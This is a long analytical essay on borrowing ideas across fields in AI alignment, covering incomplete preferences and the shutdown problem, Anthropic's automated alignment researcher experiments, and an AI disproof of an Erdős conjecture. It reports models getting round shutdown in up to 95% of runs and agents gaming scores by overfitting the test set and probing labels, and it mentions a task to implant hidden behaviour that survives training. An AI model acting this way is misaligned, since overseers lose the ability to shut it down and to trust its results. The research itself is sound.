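Philosophers and economists have studied incomplete preferences since at least 1962, when Robert Aumann published a theory of them. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may prefer neither without being indifferent. If they were indifferent, a £100 rise in the law salary would make them choose law, but it usually leaves them torn. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) remarked that researchers in fields that use models of preference without specialising in them knew relatively little about these discussions.

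Elliott Thornley applied the idea to the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable agent that neither resists being shut down nor tries to cause it. Alignment researchers had earlier studied ways to make an agent indifferent to shutdown, but simple indifference is unstable. Suppose an agent collects coins in a run that may be short or long. A useful agent prefers a long run with two coins to a long run with one. If it is also indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with one coin, then to be consistent it must prefer the long run with two coins to the short run with one, so it has a reason to prevent an early shutdown. This conclusion doesn't follow if the agent simply lacks a preference between short and long runs.

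In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both are the same length. He proves that this, together with other conditions, makes an agent ignore how likely each length is when it chooses. The agent would then pursue its task without using resources to delay or hasten its shutdown.

The other conditions matter because real choices are gambles, and gaps between outcomes don't determine how to choose between gambles. Suppose a person judges options by two standards and prefers one option to another only if it does better on both. Option A scores 4 on the first standard and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 4, and C scores 1 on both, so she prefers neither A nor B to C. A coin toss between A and B scores an average of 2 on each standard. Under the usual theory she prefers the toss to C, even though either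 result gives her an option she doesn't prefer to C.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that a principle forbidding such preferences conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. The paper favours giving up Independence. Anyone who borrows the idea of incomplete preferences therefore also takes on an unsettled dispute, as with safety cases.

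To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues designed a new reward in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. It shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of run, and they tested it on simple agents that collect coins on a grid. They scored "neutrality" by the Shannon entropy of the lengths the agent chooses, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that splits 90/10 scores 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. They scored "usefulness" by the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length of its run. The agents learned to score well on both.

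Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They report that, in tests unlike the training, the trained agents were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when shutdown happened.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed objections in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The paper first addresses a theorem from 2024, which Thornley published to show that the shutdown problem is hard. Under the theorem's six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One condition is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

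Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on the pavement but drops it when he asks. An urgent shutdown request is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent with any respect for people's wishes will not be indifferent to defying it. Thornley's defenders could answer that alignment researchers worry precisely about agents that lack such respect. Thorstad accepts that this assumption would rescue the argument, but says they would have to defend it separately, since an agent that sometimes disobeys is still far from one that would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

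The evidence from existing models is mixed. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them midway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three models how to comply, they stopped resisting. Some of the original behaviour probably came from misunderstanding the instructions.

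Thorstad's other objection is that a neutral agent can miss out on large rewards. Suppose a run lasts two steps and yields one coin, but the agent can press a button that extends it to five steps and yields 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because it collects every coin available in whichever run it has. The loss can grow without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable.

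This is a real drawback, but only where an agent can lengthen its own run, a power the proposal is meant to make it indifferent to using. A developer who wants a longer run can usually grant one. The drawback would be harder to avoid in jobs where staying in operation is part of the task, such as keeping a hospital's computer system running.

### Preferences as evidence

Thornley changes the structure of an agent's preferences, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether preferences should be the aim of alignment at all. They argue that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, people's ratings of a model's answers are data about standards such as harmlessness, and developers are mistaken when they describe learning from those ratings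 as recovering somebody's true reward function.

If a rater enjoys flattery and her preferences are the target of training, the model should flatter her. If her preferences are instead treated as evidence of what a good assistant does, the developer has a reason to discount her high rating of a flattering answer, or to ask her whether the answer was honest rather than which answer she liked. But somebody still has to decide what a good assistant is, and people disagree about that, as they do about much else in ethics.

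AI companies already do something close to this when they write long descriptions of how a model should behave and train it to follow them, whether or not they got the idea from philosophers. The idea also resembles Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point that norms from outside a contract fill its gaps. Arb Research lists Gillian Hadfield and Zhi-Xuan among the people working on AI systems that follow something like a social contract. It estimated that this work had five to ten full-time staff.

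### Who carried the ideas across

| Idea | In the source field | In alignment | Who brought it | What they had to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitask incentives, incomplete contracts | By 1991 | 2018 | A scholar of law and economics with a computer scientist | A match between contracts and rewards, and later a solvable model |
| Evolution's mismatch of goals | By 1992 | 2007 | Writers on AI | Very little |
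| Self-other overlap | By 2018 | 2024 | Staff of a technology company | A measure of overlap and a way to train on it |
| Incomplete preferences | By 1962 | 2024 | A philosopher | A rule about length, a reward and two scores |

In the two most carefully argued cases, someone trained in the source field brought the idea to alignment. Gillian Hadfield held posts in law and economics. Thornley was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and had worked mainly on the moral importance of future generations before he turned to AI. Engineers likewise brought over barrier functions. But outsiders aren't always needed. Alignment researchers themselves brought over the study of shared failures, and the evolution analogy became one of alignment's most influential ideas without much help from biologists.

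The need to rebuild borrowed ideas is more consistent. Suggesting that an agent should have incomplete preferences is easy, but Thornley also had to decide which preferences to leave out, prove what would follow and, with colleagues, design a reward that produces such preferences. People rebuilt the idea of evolution the least, and critics of that analogy mainly complain that its parts don't correspond. If this pattern holds more widely, an AI system that names a promising field will have done a small share of the work, and its value will depend on whether it can also do the rest.

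But the table includes only ideas that somebody brought into alignment, and mostly ones that became well known. If an alignment researcher spent a month on auction theory and found nothing, she probably didn't publish that. Specialists may appear so often because only they notice such ideas, or because other researchers listen to an economist who talks about economics. The table also can't include ideas that nobody has brought over, which matter most for the hope that AI could supply what researchers missed.

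A fairer sample would start with the main results in a standard textbook on contract theory, chosen before looking at any alignment papers. One could then check whether alignment researchers have used each result. Some would be in use, some would have been tried and dropped, and some would not appear in alignment writing at all. A specialist could judge how many of the last group deserved a try, which would give the first real estimate of how much the field has missed.

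## What automated alignment researchers propose when left to choose

People brought most of the ideas in the last two sections to alignment. Two experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in 2026 give the most direct evidence of what AI agents do when they choose the methods themselves. In both, copies of its model Claude worked on alignment problems for days and got a score for each attempt. The researchers sorted the agents' proposals by type, so we can see how far the agents strayed from the usual approaches, although neither experiment was designed to test borrowing from other fields.

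### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, April). A weak model labels a set of training examples, often wrongly, and the researcher must train a stronger model on those labels so that it ends up much better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each example was a pair of chatbot answers, and the label was meant to mark the one people prefer.

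The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80%. If the strong model reaches 65% after learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

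Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents, which worked separately but shared results and code, reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 score probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit as often as they liked and so practise on the test set. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Results on new problems are better evidence. When the researchers tried the agents' best method on these, it scored 0.94 on checking maths and 0.47 on checking code, about double what the best human-tuned method achieved on code. The agents' second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the code results worse.

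Each of these agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine got no suggestions and soon settled on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost three times the human score, which puts its score a little under 0.7.

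To measure how varied the agents' choices were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and distillation, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment. If all nine agents are working on self-training, the entropy is 0. If six are, and the other three are each working on a different family, it is about 1.4 bits. If all nine are working on different families, it is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular families that would be just as diverse, so 1.4 bits is like having between two and three families in use. Entropy fell sharply in the team without suggestions but not in the team that had them.

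While developing the experiment, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas for agents to carry out later. This worked much worse. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and more rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted time. These trials were small, but Claude wrote the ideas before seeing any scores, so the scores can't explain the skew.

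In another of their small trials, agents did best when they could browse all the team's findings as files. They did worse when they had to query a database, because they tended to type keywords, and an agent can't type a keyword for an idea it hasn't thought of. Wen and colleagues compare browsing to the way researchers read widely and find connections that a targeted search would miss.

### How far from alignment the ideas came

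Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. They chose these as interesting cases, so the typical proposal was probably closer to standard practice.

| Method | PGR | What it does | Origin of the main idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency search with evolution strategies | 0.93 | Finds a direction inside the strong model that seems to track truth, then makes random changes to the model and favours those that make its answers confident and consistent | Interpretability, optimisation |
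| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels | Statistics |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own representation of them | Weak-to-strong research |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's confident labels first, then on everything | Information theory, at least in name |
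| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trusts labels that the student finds learnable and softens the rest | Information theory |

The EM posterior method is the clearest example of an idea borrowed from another field. EM, or expectation maximisation, is a procedure that statisticians have used since the 1970s, including to estimate how often different doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the right diagnosis. The agent's version uses it to correct for errors in the weak teacher's labels. Suppose the strong model, before training, assigns a 70% probability to answer A being better than answer B, but the teacher's label is B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on examples like this one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is (0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or 61%, so the method changes the label to A. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability of A would fall to 21% and the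 method would keep the teacher's label. The method then trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's errors, and repeats.

An agent borrowed this from a field close to machine learning. Machine learning developed alongside statistics and information theory, and its students learn both. Even the penalty that a model minimises in pretraining is a quantity from information theory. An alignment researcher with ordinary training could easily have thought of the EM method. Engineers devised evolution strategies in the 1960s, and computer scientists have used them ever since, although the name suggests biology.

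The MDL curriculum takes little more than its name from minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best theory of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of theory and data together. The agent's method uses the teacher's confidence as a rough sign that an example is compressible, without computing a description length, and trains on the confident half first. The idea that students should start with easy examples would justify this order equally well.

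Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas alien, and give overlap density as their example. But Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had already used that name for the same problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They proposed that a strong student surpasses its weak teacher by learning from examples that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, and they gave a procedure for finding such examples. The weak model can recognise the easy pattern, but only the strong model can learn the hard one. The agent's method of scoring examples is different and may well be new, but the agent much more likely knew the concept from the literature on weak-to-strong supervision than invented the same name independently.

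### The transfer to a production model

The EM method is also the one Wen and colleagues tried at full scale. They applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and a dataset about helpfulness. The best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this trial as using the agents' most effective method, but the research report identifies the method as EM.

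The reason they give is that the strong model's preferences between answers were too weak before training for the method to work on this data. This fits the arithmetic above. If the model starts at 50%, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the teacher's label is correct equal to the teacher's reliability, so the label stands whenever the teacher is right more than half the time. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, since they only asked it to choose A or B in a single word and did not let it reason first.

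One trial of one method is weak evidence, so the idea may still work. But the small and large problems were similar only on the surface. Both were about which chatbot answer people prefer, and they lacked the structural similarity that the method needed. If an idea can fail to transfer between two problems this alike, an agent will probably have more trouble transferring one from another discipline.

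### Ten alignment failures, 1,601 methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a wider set of problems. Each team of five agents tried to fix one of ten faults in small language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and received scores on several public benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

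Each method was scored by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed, so raising a benchmark from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also beat the untrained models on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in all ten cases the small models became worse at following detailed instructions, by up to 12 points, though never by enough to fail the researchers' check.

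The agents got these results with very similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of submissions proposed training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Only two of all 1,601 proposals relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The researchers call each problem a "method monoculture".

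The agents did try other methods. On jailbreaks, and on a fault the researchers call concealing uncertainty, they switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it began to score better. On sycophancy, about three quarters of the proposals in the main run also used activation steering, which shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction, to produce cleaner answers to learn from. When the researchers banned everything except ordinary training on example answers, the best sycophancy score fell from 26% to between 4% and 6%. Allowing one form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from a frozen copy of itself, brought the score back to 19%, so the agents had good reason to concentrate on that technique.

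These categories could also hide an idea borrowed from another field, because they describe how an agent trained the model and not what it trained the model on. An agent that took its scenarios from inspection games and then trained the model on its own honest answers would still count towards a figure like the 98%. Chen and colleagues based their entropy measurements on families of methods drawn from the published research on each fault, so an idea from economics would have had no family of its own. High entropy would show that agents were using many familiar approaches, and they could still have borrowed ideas from other fields if entropy was low.

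However, the published examples show no sign of unacknowledged ideas from other fields. The paper prints the winning proposal on deception in full. The proposal is to train a model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly, and to correct a false statement in a prompt while accepting a true one. It cites seven works, all on language models.

Familiar methods may be enough when the problem is well known. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, but was not allowed to propose new training methods. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

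### Twenty-eight human researchers

To judge whether the agents were unusually conventional, we need to know what people would have proposed. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers to spend up to eight hours on each idea. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten faults. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people never saw a score and could not revise, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average and the agents closed 85%, but the human average covers single attempts, while the agents' average covers only the best attempt from each run.

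For originality the comparison is fairer. Three Claude models with web search rated each idea from 1 to 100 on how far it was from published work, and on how surprising it would be to someone who knew the literature. Chen and colleagues give these averages:

| | Distance from published work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| Typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |
| Agents' winning methods | 42 | 36 |

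On the surprise scale, scores from 21 to 40 mean an obvious combination of standard techniques, and scores from 41 to 60 mean a sensible adaptation that isn't immediately obvious. People were therefore only a little more original than the agents. The best human idea for deception used the same core mechanism as the agents' winning idea, and it too cited only research on AI models. Alignment researchers with eight hours and a list of benchmarks also seem to keep to the familiar literature. An agent that does the same is no worse than they are in this respect, but it doesn't supply ideas they missed.

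Chen and colleagues then gave the agents one human idea as a starting point in each of 30 runs. They told the agents to implement it faithfully, build on it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose for themselves.

They also used jailbreaks to test whether a variety of human ideas would help. Some teams got five different human ideas, one per agent, others shared a single idea, and others got none, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits of entropy, equivalent to nearly four equally popular families, while teams that shared one began at 1.5 bits, or nearly three families. The difference was gone after about 20 methods. By the second half, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven proposals belong to the same family.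 The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead.

### Rejecting unsurprising ideas

Agents can propose less obvious ideas if a rule forces them to. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues let an agent train a model only if a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated its proposal above 60 for surprise. The agent could resubmit without limit.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
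|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise rating of the best method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Gap closed on the benchmarks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Behaviour in the audit | Better than with the filter | Barely better than untrained | Worse than with the filter | Much safer |

The rule made higher surprise ratings almost inevitable. The scores did not fall, which is more interesting because it means the agents could find good methods besides the standard ones. In the audit, where another AI system invents conversations meant to provoke the fault, the surprising method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Each fault had only one run, so chance could explain much of this. Elsewhere in the paper, repeated runs of the same sycophancy set-up differed by more than the six to nine points the researchers were trying to measure, so an 11-point gain is uncertain.

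The filter is also poorly suited to finding ideas imported from other fields. Chen and colleagues told the judge to rate the core training mechanism and to give no credit for novelty of application. A judge that followed these instructions strictly might recognise a standard result from the theory of inspection and mark it down, even if no alignment researcher had ever used it.

### Did the set-up cause the convergence?

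Before the August agents proposed anything, four other agents surveyed the literature for them. Each covered one area: general methods of safety training, methods for the particular fault, the causes and measurement of that fault, or recent adjacent work. They described each method with the settings needed to reproduce it. An agent that starts with a list of methods for reducing sycophancy will probably use one of them. The August agents could also have searched the web for ideas from a field like auction theory, but nothing directed them to do so.

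The scoring also favoured standard methods over ideas from other fields. An agent with half an hour of training time and a public leaderboard gains most by improving the top-ranked method, whose code it can read. Ideas that alignment borrowed earlier needed a lot of rebuilding before they worked, so a rough first version of a new one would probably lose to a well-tuned standard method, and the agent would drop it. The researchers attribute the near absence of reinforcement learning to the limit on training time. Agents also had to submit a program that trains a small model, and many ideas from safety engineering or contract theory don't fit in one because they concern organisations and oversight.

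A simple test of this explanation would be to withhold the survey and see whether the proposals become more diverse. Chen and colleagues ran agents on sycophancy without the survey, but they report only that the score was lower (21% compared with 29%, with no internet access in either case), not whether diversity changed.

The April experiment is more informative. Its agents had no survey, only common tools and working code for a few baseline methods, yet the team without suggestions still converged. The ideas Claude wrote in advance also leaned towards self-training, before any agent had a score to improve. A survey and a leaderboard can strengthen the convergence, but some of it seems to come from the model itself, as one would expect if models produce common answers first.

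Case studies in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the organisation Arcadia Impact, support this. Teams of four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours at a time. One team had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. The agents reached the maximum official score immediately, which made the score useless. They then devised harder tests for themselves and did the best work of any run in the study. When the researchers repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new team also built harder tests and tried equivalent strategies.

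Another task was to gather evidence that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers. Two teams running on different Claude models both examined the same piece of testing software and calculated what share of its code changes Claude had written, though nobody had suggested this. Two people would be unlikely to come up with such an odd idea independently. Removing the pressure of a score may lead agents to do better research, but on this evidence it doesn't make different teams' ideas much more varied.

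### Why starting directions helped in April but not in August

The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether agents benefit from being pointed in different directions, probably in part because the kind of direction differed. The April suggestions were vague, so an agent told to try interpretability tools could still choose among hundreds of ideas and drop the bad ones. The August agents got a complete method and had to implement it faithfully before changing anything. Those methods were more like the ready-made ideas that did so badly in April.

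The directions also affected the agents for longer in April, keeping them spread out. In August, the five human ideas stopped making a difference within about 20 methods. The August instructions invited agents to leave a losing idea, and agents could see from the leaderboard when an idea was losing.

The value of varied starting points also depends on how good the agents' default approach is. In April, a team left to itself stalled at about 0.7 when 0.97 was possible, so moving some agents to other approaches could help a lot. But researchers had already worked on the August faults for years, and the standard remedies in the survey were good. If the familiar approach is close to the best available, varying the starting points mainly produces worse attempts.

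The August result also has more data behind it, with 30 runs on each side of the comparison. Because agents in a team share their findings, the April comparison amounts to one team against another on a single problem, and a lucky discovery by one agent could have raised its whole team's scores. The April result is too little evidence to conclude that vague directions generally raise scores, although their effect on diversity seems clearer.

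In both experiments, the directions spread the agents only over approaches that the field already had. The two April suggestions that Anthropic gives as examples belong to machine learning, and the August ideas came from alignment researchers.

### Does diversity matter?

Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of the agents' search did not correlate with performance. Their main evidence is that, during a run, entropy stayed roughly level or fell slightly while the best score kept rising. But a best score can never fall, whatever the agents do. The comparison shows that agents can keep improving while they explore narrowly. Finding out whether broader teams do better would require comparing teams that differ in breadth. The test with five human ideas was meant to do this, but the teams differed only for about the first 20 methods, too briefly to show much about sustained variety.

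The timing of the gains can also be interpreted in more than one way. Runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, which the researchers describe as the exploratory phase. But early gains are usually the easiest in any search, and diversity was only slightly higher then than later.

*FML-bench* (2025), a study of AI agents on machine learning research tasks, found more support for breadth. Among agent systems running on the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to perform better. When the researchers kept the agent system and changed the model, breadth was not decisive, and the model's skill in reasoning and writing code also mattered. Agent systems differ in many ways besides breadth, so this correlation does not prove that exploring more widely raises scores.

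The two views are compatible if variety helps only when the usual approach falls short. Alignment researchers have good benchmarks and decent remedies for sycophancy and jailbreaks. People hope AI systems will supply missed ideas mostly for problems where familiar methods don't work, such as detecting a model that behaves well only when tested. Converging on the standard method would hurt agents' results much more on these problems, but neither experiment could have scored those results without a benchmark.

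## Results in which a model crossed fields unasked

Anthropic's alignment agents kept to familiar methods, but models have done better on some problems in pure mathematics. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about points in the plane by using a part of number theory that few geometers know well, though nobody had told it to look there. This is the best answer so far to Dwarkesh Patel's question of why models that have read so much don't make new connections. How good an answer it is depends on what the model was given and how distant the connection was.

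### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line form eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing forms 12.

A finer grid can give each point more neighbours at distance 1. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* gives the example of a grid with spacing 1/5. A point well inside it has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because you can get there by going five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other (3² + 4² = 5²). With spacing 1/√65, each such point has 16 neighbours at that distance, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

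The points of Erdős's grid can be written as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The number 4 + 7i stands for the grid point four steps across and seven up. Some ordinary primes split into two factors here, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). If you pick one factor from each pair and multiply them, you get a point at distance √65 from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four ways to pick, and rotating each result by quarter turns gives all 16 neighbours.

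Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes keep getting bigger. With 5, 13, 17 and 29, a point has 64 neighbours, but they are 179 grid steps away, so most points have all 64 only if the grid is very large. Erdős showed that the best grids have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, about n^(4/3).

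### Larger number systems

The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems in which one prime splits into many more factors. Mathematicians call these systems number fields and build them by adding roots of equations to the ordinary fractions. A field's size is called its degree, and the field of the Gaussian integers has degree 2.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, which needs only the prime 101. In the Gaussian integers, 101 splits into one pair of factors, 10 + i and 10 − i. If you add the square roots of 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33, the same prime splits into 32 pairs, so there are more than four billion ways to pick one factor from each pair.

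The whole numbers of these larger fields no longer form a grid in the plane, so the proof arranges them as a grid in a space of many dimensions, keeps those within a fixed bound in every direction, and then projects them onto the plane. Factorisation also becomes less orderly, and some of the choices no longer correspond to actual numbers. The proof therefore needs an infinite sequence of ever larger fields in which this loss stays limited. Number theorists already knew how to build such a sequence, called a Golod–Shafarevich tower.

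Let f be half the degree of the field. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* shows that the number of points in the arrangement, n, is at most e^(Bf), and that the points have on average at least e^(γf/2) neighbours at distance 1, where B and γ are positive constants. The average number of neighbours is therefore at least n^(γ/(2B)). Unlike Erdős's extra term, this exponent doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

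The original proof gave no figure for the exponent. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that some arrangements of n points have more than n^1.014 pairs one unit apart. Each doubling of n then raises the guaranteed average number of neighbours per point by about 1%. By July others had raised the exponent from 1.014 to more than 1.035.

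The advantage appears only for enormous n. Understanding AI shows a small, similarly built arrangement in which 1,345 points form 5,916 pairs, fewer than the 7,632 formed by a square grid of 1,296 points. Anyone who experimented with small cases would have concluded that Erdős was right.

### What the model was given

OpenAI published the prompt, which another AI system wrote. The prompt defines the problem, asks for a proof or disproof of Erdős's bound, and rules out partial progress as an answer. It does not mention number theory or suggest trying other fields, so the result is unprompted transfer by the definition used here. OpenAI (2026) says it was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and that the model had no special training for mathematics and no program to guide its search.

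The prompt did help in two small ways. It treated a disproof as an equally good outcome, whereas most mathematicians believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. It also included the log log n in the bound, which comes from counting the factors of whole numbers and so hints faintly at number theory.

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows roughly how the model got there. It is an edited summary, and according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert has seen the original. The summary opens with Erdős's grid and the primes that split. The model then tries and drops many other approaches, including cubes in many dimensions, roots of unity, graph colouring, rigid frameworks and finite fields. It considers algebraic numbers of higher degree early on and drops those too.

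The model returns to number fields after observing that any best arrangement can have coordinates that solve polynomial equations, though the degree of those equations may be enormous. It treats this first as an obstacle and then as a possible source of counterexamples, and writes "Number fields deserve a closer look." Soon afterwards it describes almost exactly what the proof needs, an endless sequence of well-behaved fields in which a fixed prime keeps splitting. It then writes that it has no ready-made theorem for this, and turns to other ideas again before coming back.

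The model reached the idea gradually. It started from an example that already contained some number theory and ruled out most of the alternatives. Long reasoning seems to have helped it get past the familiar answers.

### How far apart were the fields?

Geometry and number theory were closer here than their names suggest, since Erdős's own construction can be read as number theory. Bram Cohen, in *The Unit Distance Problem*, finds it plausible that the model was directly inspired by that construction. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, calls the new construction a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of the old one.

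In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao places the two constructions on a continuum. Erdős's construction keeps the field fixed and uses more and more primes, while the one from OpenAI's model keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger fields. A third construction, found later with Anthropic's model Mythos, lies between them, with the number of primes and the size of the field growing together. Tao can easily imagine a history in which somebody found this middle construction first and then refined it.

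But this step was not easy. Sawin explains in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues that the obvious generalisation is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives exactly Erdős's bound whichever field you choose, so a mathematician who tried it would have no reason to think the field mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in number fields, but only in fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

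So at least one person had noticed that number fields might be relevant and had given up on them. Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to do: spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to be useful, and know enough of the theory to see that suitable fields exist. Broad training most clearly supplies the fourth. The first two depend more on patience and belief, and a model that can work through hundreds of pages on an unlikely approach has an advantage there even if it knows no more than the experts.

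Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, believes that the group could have found the counterexample themselves in about the time they spent studying it, but that nobody would have had a reason to assemble such a group. Daniel Litt suggests that such solutions may go unfound because specialists settle on a mistaken belief or a poor approach, or because the solution needs ideas from areas they don't know. If so, he writes, specialisation has "cost us some high-quality science", which is close to Robin Hanson's complaint about universities.

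Timothy Gowers proposes measuring the distance by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof, with extra weight for surprising hints. For this proof, the hints might start with looking for a counterexample, followed by generalising Erdős's grid and then using fields of increasing degree with primes of limited size. Gowers thinks the list would be fairly short. His measure is a finer version of the four degrees of prompting, and researchers could also use it on alignment ideas.

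Once the connection was public, Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques on the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's open problems, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Bloom said that knowing something might be possible makes you willing to try harder. A model that brings an idea from another field into alignment research might help in the same way, even if its own version of the idea is rough.

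### How reliably models find it

After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of computation. With the most computation, the model solved it about half the time, according to Understanding AI, which cites OpenAI's chart. That rate is high for such a hard problem, but OpenAI measured it on a problem it knew the model could solve, so it doesn't show how often a model will find a useful idea from another field on a problem picked at random.

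Two later results involved other models. Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. The model could carry out the argument but apparently needed help starting in the right direction, like the students who could use the fortress story once someone told them it was relevant.

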